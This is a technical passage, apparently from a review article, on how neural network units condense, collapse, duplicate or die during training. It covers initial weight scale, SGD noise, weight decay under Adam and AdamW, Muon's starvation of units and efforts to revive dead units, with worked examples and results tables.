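The initial scale has a similar influence in transformers, the architecture behind language models. Xu and colleagues describe an experiment with four simple arithmetic functions, which form 16 ordered pairs. The model trained on 14 of these pairs. With large starting weights, it only memorised the training data. With smaller ones, it handled new numbers in the 14 pairs it had seen, and with the smallest, it also solved the two unseen pairs. Condensation was stronger when the starting weights were smaller, but this does not show that condensation caused the improvement, since the starting scale affected both.

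Which initial weights count as small depends on the network's width. *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2020) derives the boundary from a rough estimate. If the outgoing and incoming weights have standard deviations β₁ and β₂, a network of m units can initially produce outputs of size mβ₁β₂ at most. If this number grows with width, the network can fit its targets with almost no change to its weights. If it shrinks, the weights have to grow a lot, unless the outgoing weights start so much smaller than the incoming ones that growth in the outgoing weights alone is enough.

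The following figures assume 100 inputs and one output. He and Xavier are two common rules for choosing starting weights.

| Starting weights | mβ₁β₂ at 10,000 units | mβ₁β₂ at 1,000,000 units | Behaviour as width grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| He | 20 | 200 | lazy |
| Xavier | 2 | 2 | on the boundary |
| Standard deviation 1/m in both layers | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | condensed |

Luo and colleagues prove that, as the width goes to infinity, the relative change of the incoming weights tends to zero on the lazy side and to infinity on the condensed side. The proof for the condensed side assumes that training reaches a low loss, which does not always happen, as the three-point example shows. The evidence that the units also gather in a few directions is experimental. In networks of up to a million units, the grouping grew tighter with width on the condensed side and stayed about the same on the boundary.

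### Where practical networks stand

Most practical networks start from weights far larger than those in the proofs. According to *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025), He initialisation with one learning rate for all layers is the dominant choice for large vision and language models. In deep networks, where neighbouring layers widen together, Xavier weights shrink with width at the same rate as He weights.

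In theory, such networks are in the lazy regime if they are infinitely wide and the training steps are small. But real networks learn features, as *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) points out. Chizat and colleagues found that convolutional networks were less accurate when forced to train lazily, so lazy training is unlikely to explain why ordinary ones succeed.

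Large learning rates explain part of the gap. For squared error, theory predicts that a learning rate large enough to change the features of a very wide network would make training unstable. The 2025 study of learning rates proves that cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, allows an intermediate regime in which the raw output scores grow without limit as width increases, but the loss, gradients and activities remain stable and the features in every hidden layer keep changing. The maximal-update parametrisation, a different rule for scaling weights and learning rates, is designed to keep training stable while the features in every hidden layer change.

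But a network's features can change without any of its units being idle. As Zhang and colleagues increased the starting weights in their simulations, the plateaus became shorter and the weights passed the saddles at a greater distance. At intermediate scales the networks still learned roughly from simple to complex. In their account, this behaviour depends on the distance to a manifold of low effective width rather than on the size of the weights. A linear network that began with large weights of low rank plus a small perturbation also went through plateaus. Ordinary random weights have no such structure, so a practical network starts with all its units in use and has to lose some of them to become narrow.

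### If more units keep lowering the loss

Even when training starts from tiny weights, a network stays narrow only while it has nothing more to learn or is stuck. In the linear example, the effective width stopped at two because two modes fitted the targets exactly. If the network had two more outputs, with targets 0.1·x₃ and 0.01·x₄, the third mode would reach half its strength at about t = 58 and the fourth at about t = 460. Up to a small tolerance, the effective width would be two at t = 20, three at t = 100 and four at t = 1,000.

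Photographs and text probably contain a long series of progressively weaker patterns. On data like these, the number of units in use keeps rising with training time, and the units still idle at the end are those that training had not yet brought into use. Xu and colleagues observed corresponding behaviour in ReLU networks of different widths, each trained 50 times on the same task. Networks of all widths tended to pause at similar losses, but the wider ones spent more of their training at the lower losses.

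## How gradient noise and weight decay remove units

Two parts of ordinary training could shrink units that are already in use or make them alike: the noise in SGD and weight decay.

### Noise that fades near idle units

As under gradient flow, no batch can separate two identical units, or move a unit whose weights and bias are all zero if its activation function outputs zero for zero input. Batch noise is weak near both states. For example, halving all the weights of a small unit roughly halves the noise in its gradient.

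Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) show in *Stochastic Collapse* that gradient noise can draw weights towards values at which the noise vanishes. Suppose each step multiplies a weight by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal probability. The weight's average over many runs stays the same, but one step of each kind leaves 75% of its original value, and ten of each leave about 6%.

The continuous version of this process is geometric Brownian motion:

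dθ = μθ dt + ζθ dB.

Here θ is the distance from the idle state, μ is the rate at which the gradient of the loss drives the weight away from it, and ζ is the strength of the noise. The random increment dB has mean zero and variance dt. Over a short time, the relative change u = dθ/θ has mean μ dt and mean square ζ² dt. Since ln(1 + u) is approximately u − u²/2, the logarithm of θ changes on average by

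(μ − ζ²/2) dt.

If μ is below ζ²/2, θ therefore shrinks to zero, even when μ is positive and the loss would fall if θ grew.

With μ = 0.5, the threshold is ζ = 1. At ζ = 0.8, ln θ rises by 0.18 per unit of time. At ζ = 1.2, it falls by 0.22, so after 50 units of time a typical θ is about 1/60,000 of its starting value. The average of θ over all runs still grows like e^(0.5t), because θ becomes extremely large in a few runs.

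A loss with two minima, such as ¼(θ² − μ)², keeps θ from growing without limit. This loss is zero at its minima, θ = ±√μ, and has a local maximum at θ = 0. The noise threshold is again ζ = √(2μ), which is about 1.73 for μ = 1.5. In simulations with that value of μ, noise of strength 1 left the weights spread around the two minima, and noise of strength 2.5 drove them to the local maximum.

Chen and colleagues derive a threshold, in terms of the data, for a single unit with one incoming and one outgoing weight. They train the unit with learning rate η and add fresh random noise of amplitude ζ to the targets at every step. For a tanh unit, the idle state attracts nearby weights if ηζ²/2 exceeds the absolute slope of the best-fitting straight line through the origin. With η = 0.1 and ζ = 1, the threshold is 0.05, so a unit with small weights that could fit a slope of 0.03 would be drawn into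 the idle state. In SGD, ζ² is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size.

### Units with many weights

The one-dimensional result does not apply directly to larger units. If the noise is equally strong in k directions, the logarithm of the distance from the idle state changes at the rate μ + (k − 2)ζ²/2. For k = 1, this is the earlier formula. For k = 2, the noise has no net effect on this rate, and for k ≥ 3 it pushes the unit away from the idle state.

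Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization*, find the same limit and conclude that beyond it the loss gradient or weight decay has to hold the unit in place. SGD's noise is stronger in some directions than in others, so it may still trap a unit with hundreds of weights if most of the noise lies along a few directions. Chen and colleagues' general theorem gives a sufficient condition for this trapping. Under that condition, weights that start close enough to an idle or duplicate state are likely to stay close, but the theorem does not show that training will bring them there.

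### Stochastic collapse in image classifiers

Chen and colleagues looked for this effect in two standard image classifiers, VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They replaced ReLU with GELU, a similar but smooth activation function, because ReLU's rescaling symmetry could allow other kinds of collapse and make the results harder to interpret.

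They counted a unit as vanishing if its incoming and outgoing weights were both below 10% of the largest norm in its layer. They grouped the remaining units that had nearly the same weights and counted each group as one independent unit. They describe the cutoff for grouping as a difference of less than 10% of the units' norms, but their distance formula, 2‖u − v‖²/(‖u‖² + ‖v‖²), squares the difference. A cutoff of 0.1 therefore lets two units of equal norm differ by up to 32% of that norm, so some of the units they counted as identical may have been only similar.

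Several layers contained large clusters of units with similar incoming and outgoing weights. Raising the learning rate or assigning wrong labels to more of the training examples generally reduced the number of independent units. In VGG-16, the fraction of independent units dropped sharply where the layers widen from 256 to 512 filters, which suggests that many of the added filters were surplus.

Longer training at a high learning rate had a similar effect. At a rate of 0.1, training loss and test accuracy had levelled off by 10,000 steps, but the number of independent units kept falling. The researchers lowered the rate to 0.01 after 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 steps. Final test accuracy was higher the later they lowered it.

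The results for batch size fit the theory less well. Smaller batches make the gradients noisier and should cause more collapse, as higher learning rates do, but the number of independent units changed irregularly with batch size. Chen and colleagues suggest this may be because SGD does not repeat images within a pass through the data, or because training randomly alters the images.

All these networks also used weight decay, with a coefficient of 0.0005. The decay at each step is proportional to the learning rate, and momentum of 0.9 makes it about ten times stronger. A weight that receives no gradient from the loss would shrink to 0.7% of its original size in 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, but only to 61% at 0.01. Raising the learning rate or training for longer therefore strengthens the effects of both weight decay and noise, so these experiments cannot show which of the two removed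 the units.

### Large steps without weight decay

*SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues, 2022) tests the effect of noise without weight decay. It rewrites SGD as gradient descent on the whole training set with random noise added to the targets. The variance of this noise is proportional to the training loss. Large steps make the weights jump from one side of a valley in the loss to the other, which keeps the loss well above zero for a while, so the noise doesn't fade during that time.

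In a simple linear model whose effective weights are products uᵢvᵢ, the gradient noise in uᵢ is proportional to vᵢ and the noise in vᵢ to uᵢ. Products that are unnecessary for the task therefore shrink towards zero, as in geometric Brownian motion. An experiment tested this with 80 examples and 200 inputs, only 20 of which mattered. The longer the steps were kept large, the fewer non-zero products remained and the better the model predicted new data. Full-batch gradient descent with large steps did not generally find the sparsest solution, so the noise was necessary.

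Training 100 ReLU units on 12 points with large steps produced a much simpler function with only a few bends. The units involved became inactive on the training points, but their weights did not go to zero.

They also trained DenseNet-100, a deep convolutional network, and measured the average share of distinct, non-zero activities in a layer, counting highly correlated activities as one. In layers near the end of the network, this share was typically 50% to 60% with small steps and 10% to 20% with larger ones. But a unit that is inactive on most images may be essential for the rest, so a share of 10% does not mean 90% of the units are redundant.

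### How weight decay can remove a whole ReLU unit

Weight decay adds a penalty of (λ/2)(a² + ‖w‖²) for a unit with outgoing weight a and incoming weights w. Rescaling a ReLU unit's weights can lower this penalty without changing the function it computes. For example, if a = 4 and ‖w‖ = 1, the squares sum to 17, and rescaling so that a = ‖w‖ = 2 reduces the sum to 8. For a fixed amplitude A = |a|·‖w‖, the penalty is smallest when |a| = ‖w‖, where it equals λA.

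A penalty proportional to a unit's amplitude A can reduce A to exactly zero. Suppose the loss without the penalty is ½(A − s)², which is smallest at A = s. Adding λA moves the minimum to s − λ if s is greater than λ, and to zero otherwise. With λ = 0.1, a unit with s = 0.5 keeps an amplitude of 0.4, and one with s = 0.05 is reduced to zero. A penalty of ½λA² would only shrink each amplitude from s to s/1.1.

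Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, work out how units shrink during training. Under gradient flow, the difference a² − ‖w‖² decays as e^(−2λt). Once it is close to zero, the unit's amplitude A changes at the rate −2A(λ − 2c), where c measures how well the unit's activity matches the errors it could correct, so the unit shrinks whenever c is below λ/2. With λ = 0.01 and c = 0.002, the amplitude falls by a factor of about 160,000 over 1,000 units of time, but never reaches exactly zero.

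Weight decay may be needed to remove a weight when removing it would not lower the loss. *Theoretical Analysis of Sparse Optimization with Reparameterization* (2026) examines models whose effective weights are products of several parameters. It reports that, without decay, training from arbitrary starting points can leave unneeded weights at non-zero values, whereas even a very small decay drives those weights to zero.

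Weight decay does not favour one ReLU unit over several proportional copies, so it can reduce a layer's effective width to one while leaving every unit active.

Weight decay favours alignment among units that are active on the same training examples. Suppose two such units have amplitude 1, positive outgoing weights, and incoming weights 60 degrees apart. A single unit of amplitude √3 (about 1.73) gives the same output on the training set, as do several aligned units with that total amplitude. Either replacement reduces the weight decay penalty from 2λ to about 1.73λ.

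Xu and colleagues used weight decay to train 200 ReLU units on a function built from two such units, starting from large weights and with only four training points. The fit was closest after 447 epochs, or passes through the training data, when the units still pointed in many directions. Their amplitudes settled by about epoch 16,000, and by epoch 80,000 the units had formed two tight groups and the learned function was close to the target. Weight decay thus produced the same grouping that small starting weights produce, but later in training. With other target functions, the units gathered in more directions than the target needed, so the final network was not always the smallest possible.

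### Adam and the treatment of idle weights

Most large models use Adam or its variant AdamW instead of plain SGD. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's usual size, so weights with small gradients still get substantial updates. Adam with L2 regularisation adds the weight decay term λθ to the gradient before this division, whereas AdamW shrinks the weights in a separate operation.

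The difference is greatest for idle weights. Suppose a weight of size 1 receives no gradient from the loss and the learning rate is 0.001. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) gives 0.1 as the usual decay coefficient for language models trained with AdamW. At this setting, the weight shrinks by 0.01% per step and takes about 46,000 steps to fall to 0.01. With L2 regularisation, the decay term is the weight's whole gradient, and Adam divides it by a running average of its own size. *Spec2Weights* (2026) points out that the weight then moves by about the learning rate at each step, whatever its size. It therefore comes close to zero in about 1,000 steps.

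Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2018), in *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that this combination removes whole filters. Their network had 1,856 convolutional filters with ReLU and batch normalisation, which standardises each filter's output and multiplies it by a learned scale. They counted a filter as inactive if this scale fell below 0.001, and deleting these filters did not change the test error.

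| Training | Inactive filters, CIFAR-10 | Test error, CIFAR-10 | Inactive filters, CIFAR-100 | Test error, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, no decay | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 40.3% |
| Adam, L2 of 0.0001 | 70% | 10.5% | 47% | 36.6% |
| Adam, separate decay of 0.0001 | 40% | 11.2% | 3% | 36.2% |
| SGD, no decay | 0% | 11.3% | 0% | 40.1% |
| SGD, L2 of 0.0001 | 0% | 11.8% | 0% | 37.4% |
| SGD, L2 of 0.001 | 27% | 21.8% | 23% | 47.1% |

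Without weight decay, no filters became inactive, even though SGD used small batches of 40 images and an initial learning rate of 0.1. Batch noise alone was not enough to switch off filters in this network. The count would have missed duplicates, so some filters may still have become copies of one another.

Mehta and colleagues suggest that filters that respond to few images are the most likely to disappear, because the loss rarely updates them while weight decay acts at every step. Larger batches are more likely to include an image that activates such a filter. With Adam and L2 on CIFAR-100, raising the batch size from 20 to 160 reduced the share of inactive filters from 57% to 29%. Stochastic collapse should also remove fewer filters when batches are larger and less noisy, so this result fits both explanations.

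Fewer filters disappeared when the network had less spare capacity. With Adam and L2, a version with a quarter as many filters lost 23% of its filters on CIFAR-10 and none on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, a much larger photo dataset with 1,000 classes, the original network lost at most 0.2%.

Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Grokking Can Be Steered* that weight decay is the cause. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 256 units to add numbers modulo 31, using Adam with L2 regularisation. Each step used the whole training set, so there was no batch noise. About 84 units in the first hidden layer still ended up nearly unused, with outgoing weights below a tenth of the layer's average.

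They tracked the process with a weighted count of units, (Σaⱼ)²/Σaⱼ², where aⱼ is the norm of unit j's outgoing weights. The count equals 256 if all the norms are the same and 1 if only one is non-zero. It was about 255 when the network first fitted the training data and had fallen to between 151 and 172 by the time the network could predict new sums. Training therefore removed units that had been in use.

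Sager and colleagues then changed only the decay, making it weaker for units with smaller gradients. The count stayed at about 254. When they instead made the gradients equally large but kept each unit's ratio of gradient to decay unchanged, the count fell to about 147. Whether a unit survived thus depended on how strong its gradient was relative to its decay.

Even so, the network did not shrink to the same minimal size at every width. The weighted count was 30 in a layer of 32 units and 332 in a layer of 2,048. In the widest layer, the researchers could remove all but 33 to 98 units and keep 95% test accuracy, so training had left many more units in use than that accuracy required.

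### AdamW and transformers

AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, removes far fewer units than Adam with L2 regularisation. Sager and colleagues trained a language model with 30 million weights and examined the hidden units of its feed-forward layers, which process each text position separately. They found that 24% of these units were nearly unused with L2 regularisation, compared with 0.9% with AdamW.

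AdamW can still remove many units in some settings. In a transformer with 4,096 feed-forward units trained on modular addition, the weighted count was only about 61% of the layer's width. The gradients had become smaller than ε, the constant of 10⁻⁸ that Adam uses to avoid dividing by zero. Below that size, Adam no longer scales small gradients up, so it barely updates units with weak gradients. This happened when weight decay also applied to the model's normalisation parameters. Limiting it to the weight matrices, as most current training code does, raised the count to about 82%.

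Some larger models also contain many unused units. *Aurora* (2026) reports that about 28% of the units in the first feed-forward layer of the language model Laguna-XS.2 were dead.

For duplicates, the evidence under Adam comes from smaller models. *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025) reports that, in a teacher–student test with Adam and weight decay, the student had more pairs of nearly identical units when the labels were noisier or the teacher was smaller. Ramachandran and Sra measured the distance between feed-forward units in a transformer trained with AdamW on modular arithmetic. Their condition for trapping held at 50% to 62% of the points they checked during training, and bursts of instability repeatedly interrupted the process. They observed that weight decay also drove units together, so noise was not the only cause.

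Xu and colleagues found that, with strong weight decay, many rows of the query and key matrices in a small transformer's attention layer came to point in similar directions, and the model did better on combinations it had not seen in training. The alignment simplified the computation within attention heads but does not show that any whole head became redundant.

A unit with many near-zero weights can still contribute through its other weights. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) compares language models with 1.2 billion weights trained with AdamW decay coefficients from 0 to 3.0. Stronger decay produced more near-zero weights, but too much decay damaged the models.

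### Whether removal improves prediction

Removing units can improve prediction by preventing the network from fitting noise. Chen and colleagues analyse this in a two-layer linear network whose modes have different strengths in the training data. With learning rate η and noise ζ, modes weaker than ηζ²/2 collapse to zero. They tested this with 64 inputs and outputs and a teacher that used only eight modes, so most of the weak modes in the data were noise. Networks trained with stronger gradient noise predicted better after the learning rate dropped.

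In this model, gradient noise acts much like weight decay. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the average strength of each mode evolves as it would under L2 regularisation with coefficient ηζ²/2. Both help by making the network fit the training data less closely, and both would remove a real but weak pattern along with the noise in the data.

Such a pattern may recover slowly after the learning rate is cut. Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the pattern has strength 0.1, so the logarithm of its weight falls at a rate of 0.2. Cutting the learning rate tenfold lowers the threshold to 0.03, and the logarithm then rises at a rate of 0.07. Because the steps are also ten times smaller, the pattern needs about 29 times as many steps to recover as it spent shrinking. A long phase at a high learning rate can therefore keep weak patterns out of the final network, which helps only if those patterns are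 mostly noise.

In image classifiers, weight decay can improve prediction without removing many units. On CIFAR-100, Adam with L2 left 47% of the filters inactive and had a test error of 36.6%, while Adam with separate decay left only 3% inactive and had almost the same error, 36.2%. Too much decay made predictions worse. On CIFAR-10, raising the L2 coefficient from 0.0001 to 0.001 increased the share of inactive filters from 70% to 83% and the test error from 10.5% to 13.1%.

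Removing units also gave no consistent advantage in the networks of Sager and colleagues. On modular addition, the network with many unused units reached 99.8% test accuracy, compared with 97.6% for one in which equalised gradients had kept the units in use. On a task that combined permutations of five objects, both kinds of network reached 100%. In the language model, adjusting the weight decay for each unit reduced the share of nearly unused units from 24% to 1.3% and lowered the error on new text.

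Andriushchenko and colleagues found that, with large steps, sparser activity accompanied lower test error. In their basic setting, DenseNet's error on CIFAR-100 was 35% with large steps and 60% with small ones. They leave open whether the sparsity caused the improvement. Their small ReLU network could not fit all the training points when the steps were larger still.

The value of weight decay in language models depends on how often the training data is repeated. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares standard language models with one billion weights, trained with and without decay. Decay gave no benefit when the models were trained once on 96 billion different tokens (pieces of text). When they were trained 96 times on one billion tokens, leaving out decay made their predictions on new text much worse. This is consistent with decay limiting memorisation, but the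 comparison did not measure whether any units became redundant.

Nearly unused units can also help a network learn a related task later. Sager and colleagues retrained their addition networks on subtraction. The network with many such units needed about 650 epochs to reach 90% test accuracy, while the one that had kept its units in use needed about 1,480. When the researchers deleted the nearly unused units before retraining, the first network needed about 1,200 epochs, although the deletion had not affected its accuracy on addition.

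## Dead units and what their death shows

A dead unit no longer responds to any training example and does not recover. Deleting it leaves the training loss unchanged, so the trained network does not need it. But the network might have reached a lower loss if the unit had stayed alive, so the number of dead units does not measure how much spare capacity the network had.

### How a ReLU unit dies

Suppose a network consists of one ReLU unit with incoming weight 0.5, bias 0 and outgoing weight 1. Its training inputs are 1, 2 and 3. A step of SGD uses the input 3, whose target is −0.5. The output is 1.5, so the error is 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the incoming weight falls by 0.1 × 2 × 3 = 0.6, to −0.1, and the bias falls to −0.2.

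The unit's summed input is now −0.3, −0.4 and −0.5 on the three examples. ReLU's slope is zero for negative sums, so the unit's weights receive no further gradient.

Gradient descent cannot revive a dead unit in the first layer, because the training inputs stay the same. In a deeper layer, training may change the outputs of earlier units until the dead unit's sum becomes positive on some example. Noise added to the unit's weights can also revive it.

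Units can still die under batch normalisation, because it adds a learned offset to the standardised and scaled sum. If the sums follow a bell curve, a unit with a scale of 1 and an offset of −0.5 is active about 31% of the time, when its sum is more than half a standard deviation above average. If regularisation shrinks the scale to 0.1 and the offset stays the same, the sum must be more than five standard deviations above average, which happens for about three inputs in ten million.

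### Dead filters in an image classifier

In *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024), Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues tracked the 3,904 filters of a ResNet-18 during training on CIFAR-10. The number of dead filters jumped early in training and then changed much less. Some filters also died in networks with Leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative sums, and with Swish, a smooth activation function. For these functions, they counted a filter as dead if its activity stayed close to zero.

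Few dead filters recovered. With Adam, more than 99% of those that died stayed dead. With SGD and momentum, about 75% were dead at the end of training. Filters revived mostly when the learning rate fell, and most of them soon died again.

Higher learning rates, smaller batches and stronger regularisation all killed more filters, and Adam killed more than SGD with momentum did. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues suggest that this is because Adam scales up small gradients, so a few noisy gradients can cause large steps in a unit whose gradients are normally tiny. They expect a larger ε, the constant that limits this scaling, to reduce the number of deaths.

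Wider networks lost a larger share of their filters but still kept more live ones than narrow networks did, so filter death did not shrink them to the same size.

To study the role of noise, the researchers trained small fully connected networks on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. They subtracted the gradient for the whole training set from the gradient for a single image, which left only the noise of SGD. Training on this noise alone killed about as many units as ordinary SGD. Gaussian noise added to all the weights killed far fewer, because it also moved the weights of dead units and revived some of them. When the researchers added Gaussian noise only to live units, many more died.

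In the stochastic collapse described earlier, noise weakens gradually as a unit approaches the idle state. For ReLU units, a boundary that they can easily cross in only one direction is enough. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues model this with a weight that moves at random and stops for good when it reaches zero. If it starts at w₀ and the learning rate is η, the chance that it is still moving at time t is

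erf(w₀/√(2ηt)),

where erf is the error function of statistics. With w₀ = 1 and η = 0.01, this chance is 68% at t = 100 and 8% at t = 10,000. In the model every such unit eventually dies, but in real networks the number of dead units levels off as the network fits its data and the gradients fade.

A unit can thus die because it started near the boundary or took a large step, even if the network could have used it. For example, *Synaptic Stripping* (Whitaker and Whitley, 2023) reports that raising the learning rate gradually over the first five epochs, instead of starting at its full value, reduced the number of dead units in vision transformers on CIFAR-10 from 2,787 to 1,511.

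The same study contains some evidence that death reflects spare capacity. With the gradual start, 1,511 units died on CIFAR-10 and 2,001 on SVHN, a collection of house numbers. Both data sets have ten classes. Fewer units died on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes (1,051 units), and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 (995 units). Tasks with more classes may need more units, but the two data sets with more classes also had fewer images per class.

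### Deleting dead units and killing live ones

Dufort-Labbé and colleagues based a pruning method, Demon Pruning, on the death of units. It penalises the scales in the normalisation layers, with a strength that first rises and then falls, and adds weak noise to the weights of live units. Every 1,000 steps it deletes the dead units.

In tests on ResNet-18, deleting dead filters during training made little difference to the final accuracy. The few filters that might have revived would therefore have added little to it.

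But killing large numbers of units did reduce accuracy. On ImageNet, an ordinary ResNet-50 trained with Adam classified 75.0% of test images correctly. Accuracy fell to 71.5% when Demon Pruning removed 62% of the units, and to 66.3% when it removed 74%. Training took 19% and 39% less time, respectively, and competing methods that removed whole units lost even more accuracy. Deleting a dead unit doesn't immediately change accuracy, so most of the drop probably came from the penalty and noise, which had switched off units the network could have used.

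### Dead units in public language models

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) ran more than 20 million tokens of varied text through OPT, a family of ReLU language models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the feed-forward units were never active. Dead units occurred only in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them.

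Some of these units may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the test. Many live units in the same layers respond only to a few tokens, such as different forms of the word "weather", and the largest model has 5,351 such units. A unit that responds to one token in ten million has about a one in seven chance of staying inactive in a test of 20 million tokens. But it would have been active about 18,000 times during OPT's training on 180 billion tokens, and deleting it would remove something the model had learned.

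The number of dead units also depends on architectural details. Unlike the rest of the family, the OPT model with 350 million parameters had none. It normalises activities after each attention or feed-forward block, whereas the others normalise them before. This difference is unlikely to change how many units the task needs, so the deaths in the other models probably depend on how training proceeds as well as on spare capacity.

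In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) compared models with different activation functions on five data sets. They counted a ReLU unit as dead if its activity was always zero, and any other unit as dead if its activity stayed between −0.1 and 0.1.

| Model | Activation function | Dead in first layer | Dead in middle layer | Dead in last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
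| OPT-6.7B | ReLU | 23.35% | 0.24% | 0.14% |
| Phi-2 | GELU | 21.51% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Llama-2-7B | SiLU | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Mistral-7B | SiLU | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B and 7B | SiLU | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The threshold affects GELU and SiLU differently. Both return small negative values for negative sums, but GELU comes within 0.1 of zero once the sum falls below −1.5, while SiLU does so only below about −3.5. A unit whose sum always lies between −3.5 and −1.5 would count as dead with GELU and alive with SiLU. The models also differ in design and training, so the table does not isolate the effect of the activation function.

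### How the Muon optimiser starves units

Units with smooth activation functions can also stop learning because the optimiser barely updates them. *Aurora* describes how this happens with Muon, an increasingly popular optimiser for language models.

For each weight matrix, Muon keeps a running average of the gradients, M. The singular value decomposition of M is UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the strengths of M's independent directions. Muon's update is proportional to UVᵀ, which gives every direction the same strength. In the matrices discussed here, each row contains one unit's incoming weights.

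Suppose a layer has two inputs and two units, with average gradients (1, 0) and (0, 0.01). Muon's updates are proportional to (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the second unit's weights change as much as the first's, even though its gradient is 100 times smaller.

Suppose there are three units, with gradients (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.01, 0). With two inputs, the gradients can have only two independent directions, and both already have a strength of about 1, so Muon leaves the gradients almost unchanged. The third unit's step is therefore only 1% as large as the others'.

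A feed-forward layer usually has several times as many units as inputs, so it can contain many units like the third one. A unit with small gradients receives small updates and contributes little, so its gradients stay small. In the study's Muon-trained networks, the units in these layers split into two groups, one with normal-sized updates and one with almost none. The units with the smallest updates never recovered.

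The researchers looked for such units in public models by running text through each model and calculating the updates that Muon would have made. They counted a unit as dead if these updates were very small and its activity was below 5% of the layer's median. In Rnj-1, a model with 8.3 billion parameters, about 5,630 of the 524,288 feed-forward units (1.1%) were dead, most of them in the first ten layers. Almost exactly the same units were dead on web text, code and mathematics, so they were probably not specialised for one kind of text.

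In Laguna-XS.2, the dead units mentioned earlier are in the first feed-forward layer. The later layers use many small expert networks, each with fewer units than inputs. Muon gives the units in such networks updates of equal size, and the researchers found no dead units in the experts.

### How much of Aurora's gain comes from live units

The Aurora optimiser gives every unit in a feed-forward layer an update of the same size and, like Muon, makes the layer's update equally strong in every direction. It prevented dead units in all the experiments. Its largest reported benefit was on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question. A model with 1.1 billion parameters scored 38.8% when trained with Aurora and 29.7% when trained with Muon.

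A third optimiser, U-NorMuon, serves as a control. It calculates Muon's update and then rescales each unit's share to the same size. This also prevents dead units, but the update no longer has the same strength in every direction.

| Optimiser | Dead units | MMLU | Mean of seven other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | yes | 29.7% | 59.7% |
| U-NorMuon | no | 29.1% | 59.3% |
| Aurora | no | 38.8% | 59.8% |

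U-NorMuon kept the units alive and still scored slightly below Muon, so live units alone cannot explain Aurora's gain on MMLU. They may help only in combination with Aurora's more exact update. The gain was also confined almost entirely to MMLU, on which random guessing would score 25%. Among models with 340 million parameters, Aurora had the lowest MMLU score, 24.0%.

The loss on new text gives somewhat better evidence that keeping units alive helps. At 340 million parameters, U-NorMuon reduced this loss from 2.591 to 2.561. But in a separate comparison, only calculating Muon's ordinary update more exactly reduced it by the same amount, from 2.607 to 2.577. Aurora's advantage over Muon grew as the researchers widened the feed-forward layers. This fits the starvation account, because the more units a layer has per input, the more uneven Muon's updates can be.

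Equalising the updates also affects units that were never at risk of dying. *MUON+* (2026) argues that uneven updates lower the largest step size at which training stays stable. If so, equal updates could improve a network that has no dead units.

In theory, equal updates can also slow training down. Zhang and Lin (2026), in *The Row Normalization Puzzle in Muon*, consider a layer of m units whose gradients all point in the same direction, with one of them m times as large as the rest. Muon's update points in exactly the same direction as this gradient. With 100 units, an update that moves every unit equally has a cosine similarity of only about 0.2 with the gradient. Zhang and Lin prove that the worst-case number of steps grows in proportion to m for NorMuon, which equalises updates in a similar way, but not for Muon. NorMuon was slower than Muon on artificial problems of this kind but trained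 language models better. They leave the reason open.

### When the training data change

A unit that is useless for one task may be useful for the next. Networks that learn a series of tasks can gradually get worse at learning new ones, a problem called loss of plasticity. According to Dufort-Labbé and colleagues, several groups, including Sokar and colleagues (2023) and Dohare and colleagues, have traced this loss in some settings to a buildup of dead units. Sokar and colleagues studied "dormant" units in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the results of its own actions. Its training data therefore keep changing, and dead units often build up quickly. Practitioners in this field usually give Adam a larger ε because it works better, and Dufort-Labbé and colleagues suggest that the larger value may help by keeping more units alive.

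Sager and colleagues' networks learned subtraction faster when they kept the units that were nearly unused after learning addition. Those units were still active and could learn from new gradients. A dead ReLU unit, by contrast, can help with a new task only if the new data activate it or something else changes its weights. Demon Pruning can delete dead filters with little loss of performance in networks trained on a single, fixed data set, but this result may not hold when the task changes.

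### Reviving dead units

A more direct test of whether dead units were spare is to revive them during training, change nothing else, and see whether the loss falls.

In Boursier and Flammarion's three-point example, reviving a unit that is active only on the rightmost input could reduce the sum of squared errors from 0.54 to 0.45, so the network had lost capacity that it needed.

Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, tried reviving dead units in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They had added an L1 penalty, proportional to the average size of the units' activities, to make the model use fewer units for each token. At the penalty strength they recommend, an average of 29 of the 5,632 units in a layer were active on a given token, compared with 911 without the penalty. More than 30% of the units died, most early in training.

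The penalty had little effect on quality. Average accuracy on seven tests was 46.2% with the penalty and 46.4% without it, and the loss rose from 2.255 to 2.297.

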